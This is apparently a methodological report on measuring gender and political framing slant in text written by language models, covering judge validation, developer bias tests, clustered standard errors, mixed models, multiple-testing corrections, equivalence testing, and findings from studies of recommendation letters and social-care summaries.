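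The weights therefore pull every system's corrected rate towards the average of the expert sample and can make differences between systems look too small. They cannot reverse the order of two systems, because a higher jury rate always gives a higher corrected rate.

All 320 expert-labelled summaries came from models, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with human writers. If the jury was more likely to miss framing in human writing, that could explain some of the difference between models and people. All three jurors were also OpenAI models, so they may have missed the same kinds of framing. Evaluators who use FIFO's approach should add jurors from other developers and have experts label some of the human-written texts.

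### What developers test

AI companies use LLM judges to measure political bias in their own models, but their best-known tests concern opinions rather than people. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored the answers on five axes, each from 0 (no bias) to 1.

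| Axis | What it penalises | Would it detect slant in the ministers' descriptions? |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's political view | No |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question | No |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own | No, since neither description openly takes a side |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one viewpoint where several are legitimate | Probably not, since it concerns viewpoints within one answer |
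| Political refusals | Declining a political question without good reason | No, since the model described both ministers |

None of the axes covers the portrayal of named people. Asymmetric coverage comes closest, because it includes selective emphasis, but a grader given the description of only one minister cannot detect that the model emphasised different facts about the other.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. We can learn little about political answers from that estimate, because most conversations are not about politics. OpenAI checked the grader using reference answers written to its own standards, but the report gives no rate of agreement with human coders.

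Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reported that OpenAI planned to publish further results in the following months. A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, still referred to the 2025 test and mentioned no newer version.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair asking for help from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views and refused either request. On the first measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. These models are no longer current, but Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 still has a section on political even-handedness. It also reports a 600-prompt election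 test of whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers legitimate ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of the even-handedness judgements they both made, while human graders agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time in a similar test. The two models were therefore consistent with each other, but they could still have agreed on wrong judgements.

Anthropic's test is the easier of the two to adapt because it already compares pairs of answers and the company has published its prompts and code. An evaluator could replace the opposing opinions with matched politicians, ask for a biography of each, and replace the three grading criteria with a rubric for framing.

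## Testing whether a small difference is real

Suppose an evaluator scores 800 biographies of finance ministers, 40 of whom are women. Of the sentences about men, 61 per cent are agentic, compared with 57 per cent of those about women. This gap of 4 percentage points may be slant, but the evaluator might have found no gap with a different 40 women, or with different texts about the same women. The size of the gap that chance can produce depends more on the number of people than on the number of texts.

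### Counting people, not texts

The 800 biographies cover 40 women and 40 men, with ten texts about each. The ten biographies of one minister are not independent, because they describe the same career and draw on the same training data. If one woman is famous for forcing through a reform, she raises the women's score in ten texts at once. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) likewise warns psychologists that they overstate their sample size if they count repeated answers from one model as separate participants.

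Scores vary between ministers, because some have more agentic biographies than others, and between texts about the same minister. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between ministers and 0.16 between texts about one minister. These figures are invented but realistic, because the essays in the study by Hossain and colleagues had an overall standard deviation of about 0.16 under the neutral prompt.

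The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the study with new people and new texts:

standard error = √[2 × (0.10² + 0.16² / 10) / 40] = 0.025

Averaging ten texts about each person divides the variance between texts by 10 but doesn't change the variance between people. Only dividing by 40, the number of people in each group, reduces both. The formula includes a factor of 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain.

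The detectable gap is the true gap that a study has an 80 per cent chance of finding statistically significant. It is about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.07 here. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed to clear that cut-off 80 per cent of the time.

An evaluator who treats the 400 texts per group as independent gets a different answer:

wrong standard error = √[2 × (0.10² + 0.16²) / 400] = 0.013

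The observed gap of 0.04 is only 1.6 standard errors, which is compatible with chance, but this mistake makes it look like 3.0, which would be highly significant. It also makes the detectable gap appear to be 0.037. If men and women did not differ, the mistake would produce a "significant" gap in about 30 per cent of studies instead of 5 per cent.

The same error affects ordinary AI benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The same correction raised the standard error on another reading test by only 10 per cent. The size of the correction depends on how many scores share a passage, or a politician, and how similar those scores are.

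If an evaluator wants to make a claim about only these 80 ministers, perhaps because they are the only ones in office, then only the variation between texts matters, and the standard error is 0.011. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by NIST, the US standards agency, two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. The narrower claim is weak evidence of gender slant, though, because the model could describe these 40 women less agentically than these 40 men for reasons specific to these people rather than their gender.

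### More people or more texts

The table shows what different designs can detect, using the same two standard deviations.

| People per group | Texts per person | Texts per group | Standard error | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.042 | 0.118 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.070 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.013 | 0.037 |

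With 400 people and one text each, the standard error is 0.013. Going from 10 to 100 texts per person barely reduces the standard error, so large audits can be less precise than their size suggests. The audit by Elbouanani and colleagues has 1.9 billion data points across politicians, countries and companies, but it covers only 984 politicians, which limits the precision of any general claim about left-wing and right-wing politicians.

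Repeats are still useful when comparable people are scarce, as female finance ministers are. They also let the evaluator estimate how much texts about the same person vary, which is impossible with one text per person. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to justify the number of repeats, either by calculating the smallest gap they could detect or by adding repeats until the results settle. A pilot with ten people per group and five texts per person would give rough values for the two standard deviations.

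Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to make repeated texts more alike, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between questions. Suppose a model would call one minister decisive in 55 per cent of texts and another in 45 per cent. At a temperature of zero, it might always use the word for one and never for the other, turning a slight difference into an extreme one.

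Matched pairs reduce the standard error without requiring a larger sample, provided the evaluator analyses the difference within each pair rather than the two groups separately. If the average scores of matched women and men correlate at 0.5, the standard error for 40 pairs falls from 0.025 to 0.018, and the smallest detectable gap falls from 0.070 to 0.050.

Small studies also exaggerate the gaps they find. With a standard error of 0.025, only a gap of at least 0.049 counts as significant. If the true gap is 0.03, the study will usually miss it, and any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least 60 per cent too large.

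### A model for people, prompts and regions

When every person has the same number of texts, the evaluator can average each person's scores and compare the 40 women's averages with the 40 men's. A mixed model is more flexible. It can handle unequal numbers of texts, several prompts and more than one attribute:

score = β₀ + β₁ × woman + u_person + v_prompt + error

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so β₀ is the men's average and β₁ is how much the women's average differs from it. The person effect, u, is how much a minister's texts differ from the group average. The prompt effect, v, is the corresponding difference for each wording of the request. The error is what remains, including the variation between repeats. Statisticians call u and v random effects because they treat the people and prompts as samples from a larger population.

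Leaving out one of these effects can make another look more important than it is. For example, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that when a study collects only one answer per prompt, random variation between answers can look like an effect of the wording.

Several bias studies use statistical models of this kind. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of 617 care records and had four language models summarise each version at six maximum lengths. The regression on the resulting 29,616 rows gave each record its own baseline, so it did not treat the rows as 29,616 separate people. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, included random effects for the résumé, the language model and the pair of names. *Robust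 Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) included them for sentence templates and trait words.

To study region as well, the evaluator adds two terms:

score = β₀ + β₁ × woman + β₂ × south + β₃ × woman × south + u_person + v_prompt + error

The last coefficient, β₃, is the interaction. It measures how much the gender gap differs between regions. If β₀ = 0.60, β₁ = −0.02, β₂ = −0.03 and β₃ = −0.04, the predicted averages are:

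| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| South | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

With 80 ministers divided equally among the four cells, the standard error of the interaction β₃ is 0.050, twice that of the overall gender gap, so detecting an interaction as small as the smallest detectable gender gap would take four times as many people. A significant gap in the South and a non-significant one in the North therefore do not show that the regions differ, and the evaluator has to test β₃ itself.

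A comparison of regions also needs a random effect for country, because ministers from one country share a press and a political system. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.05 and each region has five countries, the standard error of the regional gap cannot fall below 0.032, however many ministers the evaluator adds.

The prompt effect, v, shifts men's and women's scores by the same amount when the wording changes. If the gap may also depend on the wording, the model needs another random effect to let it vary. The same issue limits Hossain and colleagues' neutral result. They treated the 400 essays per gender as independent, although all came from four pairs of biographies. Because each biography had a male and a female version, differences between biographies cancel out when the gap is calculated. But the effect of gender could still vary between biographies, and four pairs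 are too few to show how much.

Statistical models for word counts or yes-or-no features, such as whether a text mentions children, follow the same logic but use a different formula for the outcome. Software can do much of this work. For example, the free Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors, compares paired results and corrects for multiple tests.

#### Checking that the groups received the same material

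In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether five models treated job, loan and medical applications differently when only the applicant's name changed. In a side test with reworded instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.42 points lower on a five-point scale. This happened because a flawed schedule for assigning names had given Black names weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the rewording had almost no effect on the gap.

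The main test used every name with every application, so only the smaller side test was affected. An evaluator who collects part of the sample again, perhaps in a chat product, should check that that part has the same mix of people and prompts for both groups.

### Testing many words

If a model treats men and women identically and an evaluator tests 200 words at the 5 per cent level, about 10 will appear to differ by chance. Corrections for multiple testing reduce such false findings by requiring stronger evidence. Two common corrections are the Holm method, which limits the chance of making even one false finding, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results it accepts. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. The table applies both methods to five invented p-values.

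| Category | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Family | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Ability | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Credit for results | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Doubt raisers | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, four categories would be significant. Holm starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold, which leaves effort and family as significant. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and treats that category and every one with a smaller p-value as significant, which adds ability.

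The Holm correction suits a few categories chosen in advance, where each result will support a separate claim, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a long exploratory list in which some false positives are acceptable. Hoffstedde and colleagues divided their tests this way. Vohra and Ravikiran applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 36 planned comparisons together, and none remained significant.

Correcting for the number of tests does not fix a wrong unit of analysis. Like the log-odds score, a chi-squared test of total word counts treats every occurrence of a word as separate evidence. Rickman therefore counted a word as different only if it passed both a corrected test of the totals and a regression that compared the male and female summaries of each record.

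#### Confirming words in a held-out half

A search of the whole vocabulary might cover 5,000 words, so the most extreme results will include many accidents. A good safeguard is to search one half of the data and test the results in the other:

1. Divide the politicians at random into two halves, keeping matched pairs together.
2. Search the first half and write down a shortlist of, say, 20 words.
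3. Test only those words in the second half, correcting for 20 tests.
4. Report the size of each gap from the second half.

The evaluator must assign people, rather than individual texts, to the two halves. If ten biographies of one minister were spread over both halves, a word peculiar to her would produce a gap in each, and the difference would seem confirmed. The gaps in the first half are also too large on average, because the search selected words with large gaps.

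Splitting the sample makes small differences harder to detect. In the example of 40 women and 40 men, each half would have only 20 of each, and the smallest detectable gap in agentic sentences would rise from 0.07 to 0.10. Planned categories do not need a split, so the evaluator can test them on everyone.

The number of tests includes those the evaluator tried and abandoned. Changing a prompt or a word list takes minutes, so an evaluator can easily keep changing them until a gap appears. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding in advance which tests a correction will cover and disclosing discarded prompts.

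#### Comparing with ordinary variation

Another way to judge a gap is to compare it with the differences that arise when nothing relevant has changed, as the Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory did. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) got this baseline by asking models for feedback on the same essays twice without changing the writer's gender. This works well for name swaps but is not enough for real politicians, because it measures how much the texts vary, not how much the people differ. For matched pairs, the evaluator can instead randomly swap the labels "woman" and "man" within pairs several thousand times and count how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one.

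### Adjusting for length

A difference in length can create a gap in any score that depends on length. Suppose men's biographies are 30 words longer on average and every extra 10 words raises the agentic share by 0.004. Length then accounts for 0.012 of the 0.04 gap, leaving 0.028. The evaluator adjusts for length by adding word count to the mixed model.

In Rickman's study, removing a 50-token limit on the summaries raised one measure of tone by 0.045 and lowered another by 0.084. Both changes were larger than any gap between men and women.

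The evaluator should report the figure both with and without the adjustment for length, because the adjustment can hide slant. For example, if a model writes less about women because it leaves out their achievements, the shorter text is part of the slant.

### What "no slant found" can mean

A non-significant gap may mean that there is no important slant or that the study was too small to detect one. An equivalence test can distinguish these cases. The evaluator sets the smallest difference that matters before seeing the results, then tests whether the data rule out gaps that large or larger in either direction.

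If the evaluator chooses a margin of 0.05, that equals one extra agentic sentence in every two ten-sentence biographies. The two groups count as equivalent if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.05 and +0.05. The interval is 90 rather than 95 per cent because the procedure uses two tests, one in each direction, and each allows a 5 per cent chance of error.

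| Design | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people per group, 1 text each | 0.080 | 0.058 to 0.102 | A gap large enough to matter |
| 40 people per group, 10 texts each | 0.080 | 0.039 to 0.121 | A gap, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 400 people per group, 1 text each | 0.027 | 0.005 to 0.049 | A gap too small to matter |
| 400 people per group, 1 text each | 0.010 | −0.012 to 0.032 | No gap large enough to matter |
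| 40 people per group, 10 texts each | 0.010 | −0.031 to 0.051 | Inconclusive |

The last two rows have the same estimate, but only the larger study can support a claim of equivalence. Counting texts instead of people would have narrowed the interval in the last row and made an inconclusive result look like evidence of equivalence. If there is truly no gap, a study with ten texts per person needs about 87 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence.

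#### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

Ideally, the threshold for a meaningful difference would be the smallest gap that changes what readers think of a politician. The experiments on news coverage do not provide that figure for agentic sentences, so evaluators need another basis for the threshold.

One option is to use a gap from earlier research as the benchmark. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities reported in a study of charitable aid, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. This makes sense for testing whether an earlier finding holds elsewhere, but it does not show that a smaller gap is harmless.

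Another common threshold is a fraction of a standard deviation. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used 0.2, partly because 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. But the difficulty of collecting a large sample is a poor reason to call a gap unimportant. The threshold is also ambiguous when the data vary in two ways. In the ministers' example, 0.2 standard deviations is 0.020 if the evaluator uses the variation between people, but 0.038 if they use the variation between single texts.

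*Relative Bias* (2025) bases its limit on how much a set of comparison models differ from one another. This can identify an unusually biased model, but if all the models share a slant, they will all pass.

For biographies, the most defensible limit is probably a concrete one that people outside the evaluation have agreed to in advance, such as one extra agentic sentence in every second text. If nobody fixed a limit beforehand, the evaluator can still report which gaps the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such results exclusion bounds and does not treat them as evidence of equivalence. In the inconclusive case above, the data exclude a gap of more than 0.051 in men's favour, and readers can decide whether that is reassuring.

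#### An example from an audit of applications

Vohra and Ravikiran found that job applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than otherwise identical ones with White names. The 90 per cent interval reached 0.084, just inside the limit of 0.090. A small preference is therefore still possible, and they describe the result as below their corrected threshold rather than as zero.

For rankings, the first sample of job applications was too small to rule out a penalty of the published size. The researchers decided to add four times as much data after seeing this result, as they disclose. The largest penalty still compatible with the results then fell from 0.174 positions to 0.052, below the limit of 0.067. The results for ranking loan and medical applications remained inconclusive.

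They also planted known gaps in the medical rankings to see whether the analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. An evaluator of biographies could do the same by rewriting some of the women's texts to remove a known number of agentic sentences.

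### What to publish

The main result should give the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the texts it applies to. For the inconclusive case, it might read:

In 150-word English biographies of 80 finance ministers, the share of agentic sentences was 0.010 higher for men than for women (90 per cent interval −0.031 to 0.051). The smallest difference that matters was set in advance at 0.05. The interval includes both zero and 0.05, so the result is inconclusive.

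ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, its limits and any conflicts of interest. For framing slant, a full report would include:

- the question, the target and the smallest difference that matters, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them
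- the list of politicians, how the evaluator chose and matched them, and the numbers of people, prompts, texts and refusals in each group
- the gap and its interval for every category tested, including those without a significant result
- the variation between people and between texts about one person, so that others can plan their own studies
- the method of correcting for multiple tests, and any prompts, word lists or categories that the evaluator tried and dropped
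- the results with and without adjustment for length
- the word lists, the codebook, and the judge's version, instructions and error rates for each group
- the texts, their scores and the analysis code
- who paid for the evaluation and any links to the model's developer

If a language model did more than one job, such as writing the biographies and judging them, each use needs its own description. The GUIDE-LLM checklist for behavioural research, which *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, has separate entries for this.

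If an evaluator publishes all the prompts and texts, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and those models could then do well on the test without improving elsewhere. ISED suggests keeping part of a test set private. An evaluator could publish most of the politicians' names and prompts but hold back a random set of matched pairs, then check whether later models show the same gap on the published and private pairs.

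## What evaluations have found about gender

Most studies of gender in model-written text look at letters and short biographies of invented people. Older chatbots usually described men in more agentic terms than women. Tests of newer models have found smaller or less consistent gaps, and some gaps favour women. Very little of this research covers people a model already has information about.

### Letters and biographies by older models

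In an early test, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote 120 recommendation letters for people defined only by name, sex, age and occupation. The odds that a word was agentic were 1.18 times as high in letters for men as in letters for women, and the odds that it was communal were 0.91 times as high. With so few letters, these figures are only weak evidence.

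The main test in one study used Wikipedia biographies of real people, with their identities disguised and a male and a female version of each. ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, wrote reference letters from these biographies, producing 6,028 and 4,228 usable letters respectively. A program labelled every sentence agentic or communal, and both models wrote a larger share of agentic sentences about men. If half the letters were about each sex, the published test statistics imply a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation for each model. From the same biography, ChatGPT called a woman "great to work with" and a man "a standout in the industry".

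Individual words followed the stereotype less closely. The adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm" and "emotional", but those most typical of its letters for men included "kind" and "generous". Alpaca's most typical adjectives for women included "impeccable", "illustrious" and "remarkable".

Wan and colleagues also concluded that the models' inventions amplified the bias, but their test doesn't show that invention widened the gap between men and women. In letters about women, the sentences that the biography did not support were less agentic than the letters as a whole. The same was true for men. A one-sided test of whether the invented sentences about men were more agentic than the whole letters gave a p-value of 1.00, which means that the difference ran the other way. Steen and Markert did find a different gender gap in invented content. The models in their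 study favoured men when adding people who were not in the news article.

#### A better classifier

The program that labelled these letters was not very accurate. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, later tried it on a new set of sentences, and it got 66 per cent of them right. They therefore built a new classifier in three steps:

1. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had ChatGPT rewrite each one twice, in an agentic and a communal version.
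2. Two native English speakers labelled the rewritten sentences agentic, communal or neutral. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences and settled most of the rest by majority vote, with ChatGPT's intended label as the third vote.
3. They trained BERT, a small language model, on 80 per cent of the resulting 3,724 sentences and kept the rest for checking and testing.

Using both versions of each sentence was a good idea because, if the training data had contained more agentic sentences about men, the classifier could have learned to treat maleness as a sign of agency.

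The classifier labelled 91.7 per cent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.7 per cent for a word list and 52.3 per cent for a sentiment program. Real biographies are probably harder to label, because ChatGPT wrote the test sentences to be clearly agentic or communal.

#### Are models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang used the classifier on texts by three models: GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and small versions of Mistral and Llama 3. The 5,400 prompts asked for biographies, professor reviews and recommendation letters about invented people. A typical prompt asked for a biography of "Keisha, a 30 year old Black female writer".

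The published score subtracts the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. Because the two percentages add up to 100, this doubles every gap between men and women. The table instead shows how many percentage points higher the agentic share was for men than for women.

| Type of text | Comparison texts | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
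| Reviews of professors | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Recommendation letters | 2.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

All three models wrote more agentically about men in every type of text.

Wan and Chang conclude that models are more biased than human writers, but only the results for reviews support this. For biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gender gap than the human texts. The comparison is also uneven, because the human biographies were of dentists, pastors and other professionals, while the models wrote about people such as chefs and athletes. This matters because the gap varies widely by occupation. Among the human biographies, the agentic share was 16 points higher for male pastors than for female pastors, but 9 points higher for female painters than for male painters.

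Wan and Chang found no large public collection of real letters, so the comparison letters in the table were written by models, not people, from disguised Wikipedia biographies in the 2023 study. The gap was 2.3 points when a model had a detailed biography and about 5 points when it had only a name, age, race, sex and job. More information may reduce stereotyping, although the models and the people described also differed between the two sets of letters.

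The prompts may have widened the gaps by stating each person's race and sex, which someone looking up a politician would rarely do. In reviews of professors written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black women had the lowest share of agentic language of any group.

Wan and Chang also tried adding an instruction to avoid bias in agentic language. They report that this often made bias worse, but for gender alone the results were mixed. Averaged over the three types of text, their measure of gender bias fell by more than half for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and rose by about a third for Mistral. Sometimes the instruction reversed the gap. In GPT-3.5's reviews of White professors, a gap of 2.8 points in men's favour became one of 8.4 points in women's favour. Results obtained with such an instruction may not hold without it, and the same applies to the neutral prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

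#### The same model, six requests

*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result can depend on the prompt. In 2023, research assistants generated 1,400 letters with GPT-3.5 on the ChatGPT website, opening a new session for each. In the main studies, they requested one letter for each of 100 traditionally male and 100 traditionally female American names, and repeated this with six different prompts. The letters were for imaginary people, and the prompts gave no information about them except their names. The researchers counted words from fixed lists and corrected for the number of tests.

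| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
| A research position | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| A research position in Colorado | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| An early career award | More for men | No significant gap |
| An award for achievement and innovation in biology | More for women | More for women |
| A "kind colleague" award | More for men | More for women |
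| A "hardworking and compassionate colleague" award | More for women | More for women |

Whenever there was a significant gap, communal words were more common for women than for men. Agentic words were sometimes more common for women and sometimes for men, and a longer version of the same kind of request reversed the gap. It is unclear whether the request's extra length or its new wording caused the reversal.

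Kaplan and colleagues found that letters for women also scored higher on "clout", a measure meant to capture an authoritative style, for five of the six prompts. They suggest that the model was writing about women in a paternalistic tone. A simpler possible explanation is that letters for women contained more references to people such as friends and family, and social words are among those the clout formula counts.

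Using only one pair of names can reverse the result, as a smaller test within the study showed. The researchers generated 100 letters for "James" and 100 for "Mary" with the early career award prompt. Mary's letters contained more agentic words than James's, even though men's letters had contained more when the researchers used the same prompt with 200 names.

Later summaries omit this complication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7 per cent of 16 studies found gender bias. It says that Kaplan and colleagues found more agentic terms for men, but they found this for only two of six prompts. Counting studies that "found bias" can therefore make the evidence look more consistent than it is.

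### Newer models

In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) used some of the same word lists with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0. They wrote 30 descriptions of invented applicants for training posts in orthopaedic surgery and asked the model for two letters based on each, one for "Hannah" and one for "Eric". They then repeated the test using the name "Alex" for both letters and changing only the pronouns.

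The letters for Hannah averaged 310 words and those for Eric 305, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Broad measures of formality, confidence and emotional tone did not differ significantly either. The table shows the main word categories as percentages of all words.

| Category | Eric | Hannah | p-value | Alex (he) | Alex (she) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 2.15 | 2.11 | 0.761 | 2.10 | 2.18 | 0.555 |
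| Communal | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.856 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.767 |
| Auxiliary verbs ("can", "did") | 4.17 | 4.67 | 0.045 | 4.35 | 4.32 | 0.899 |
| Communication ("persuasive", "writing") | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.929 |
| Personal pronouns | 9.82 | 10.48 | 0.005 | 9.84 | 9.86 | 0.917 |
| Prosocial ("loyal", "dependable") | 2.83 | 2.81 | 0.917 | 2.79 | 3.27 | 0.003 |

These differences are probably due to chance, although Mao and colleagues call them "nuanced and systematic". The study made 60 comparisons of style and vocabulary, not counting the two lists of gendered words that served as a check. About three would be significant by chance, and four were. None of the four would remain significant after either of the standard corrections for multiple tests. The three categories that differed between Hannah and Eric also showed almost no gap for Alex, and the one that differed for Alex showed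 no gap between Hannah and Eric.

Thirty pairs are too few to show that the letters were equivalent. A rough calculation from the published figures rules out a gap of more than about one agentic word per 300-word letter between the Hannah and Eric letters. That is reassuring about agentic vocabulary, but a word count would not detect a difference in framing if the model credited Eric with a research project and described Hannah as having assisted with it.

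Mao and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of each applicant, while Kaplan and colleagues gave it only a name and a purpose. The extra information could explain why Mao and colleagues found smaller gaps, so the two studies can't establish that ChatGPT improved between 2023 and 2025.

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) also found little gender difference in German résumés that several families of models wrote for invented people. Résumés for men and women did not differ broadly in length or in the number of agentic and communal words. But counting such words can miss other kinds of slant. In the study by Guilbeault and colleagues, ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men.

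A 2026 study by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck examined stereotypes about warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images produced by ChatGPT models. Lee reports in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?* that the study found the models reproduced gender stereotypes and exceeded those in human-made content, but does not report how large the differences were. In a story or image, the model also makes up most of the details about a person, so these tasks may bring out stereotypes that would not appear in a biography based on known facts.

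A newer model is not always less biased than an older one. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared short persuasive texts that models wrote in response to male and female versions of the same prompt. The differences mostly followed stereotypes. In one of the two tests, the gap was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.1.

Models released at about the same time can differ too. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas set in a nuclear apocalypse and found that their gender biases sometimes ran in opposite directions. The study tested judgements rather than descriptions, but its result is still a good reason not to treat a study of ChatGPT as evidence about Claude or Gemini.

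### Care records of 617 people

The clearest example of slant in the selection and wording of facts comes from social care. Rickman used records that London social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020 about 617 older people (361 women and 256 men), whose average age was 82. The people were real, but the records did not identify them, so the models had no other information about them.

Rickman had Llama 3 correct the spelling and punctuation of each record and then write a version with the person's sex changed. He kept only pairs in which each sentence had the same number of words in both versions, not counting gendered words, and left out records that would not make sense for the other sex, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

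#### What Gemma did

Gemma wrote about men's health more often and more directly. Its summaries of the male versions contained 5 per cent more words about physical health and 8 per cent more about mental health. These figures come from total word counts alone, so they are less certain than the results for single words. All the words in this table passed Rickman's stricter two-part test.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses about women | Uses about men |
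|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a difference in wording unrelated to health. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him. If the summary has a length limit, describing the document takes up space that could have gone to the woman's symptoms.

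Some pairs of summaries show what was lost:

| About the man | About the woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| A "serious fall and fractured bone" | Her "current situation" and "healthcare needs" |
| "currently underweight" | "ongoing issues with inadequate food intake" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |

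Rickman checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men instead of omitting them for the women. He searched the summaries by all four models for 54 medical terms that were not in the original record. He found only 18 invented diagnoses, 11 of them for women, so the main cause was omission.

#### Why a more negative tone about men could harm women

Gemma's summaries were more negative about men. By one measure, the share of positive sentences was 4 percentage points higher for women. An evaluator who looked only at tone would have concluded that the model favoured women.

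But care services are allocated by need. A summary that lists a man's dementia, falls and infections is negative because it includes the reasons he needs help. If a summary instead describes a woman with the same conditions as managing well "despite" them, it is more pleasant to read but gives a care manager less reason to act. Rickman did not test how care workers responded to the summaries, so the harm is plausible but unproven.

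The same problem can arise with politicians. The word "protests" lowered the tone of the pension reform sentence, even though that sentence made the male minister look stronger. In other cases negative tone does harm the person, for instance when a model gives more detail about a man's corruption scandal than about a woman's. A tone score cannot distinguish these two situations, so the evaluator has to look at which facts produced the negative words.

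The tone scores were also unreliable. Scores from the two sentiment programs Rickman used had a correlation of only 0.09. He rejected a third program because it scored the original records differently when only the person's sex had changed.

#### What Llama 3 and the older programs did

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, in any theme or in any single word. On one tone measure, the results rule out a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points in the share of positive sentences.

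The design might have helped Llama 3, because it had produced the cleaned and swapped versions of every record and so was summarising text it had already processed. Rickman found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 in about 400 artificial care notes, but language models had written those notes too.

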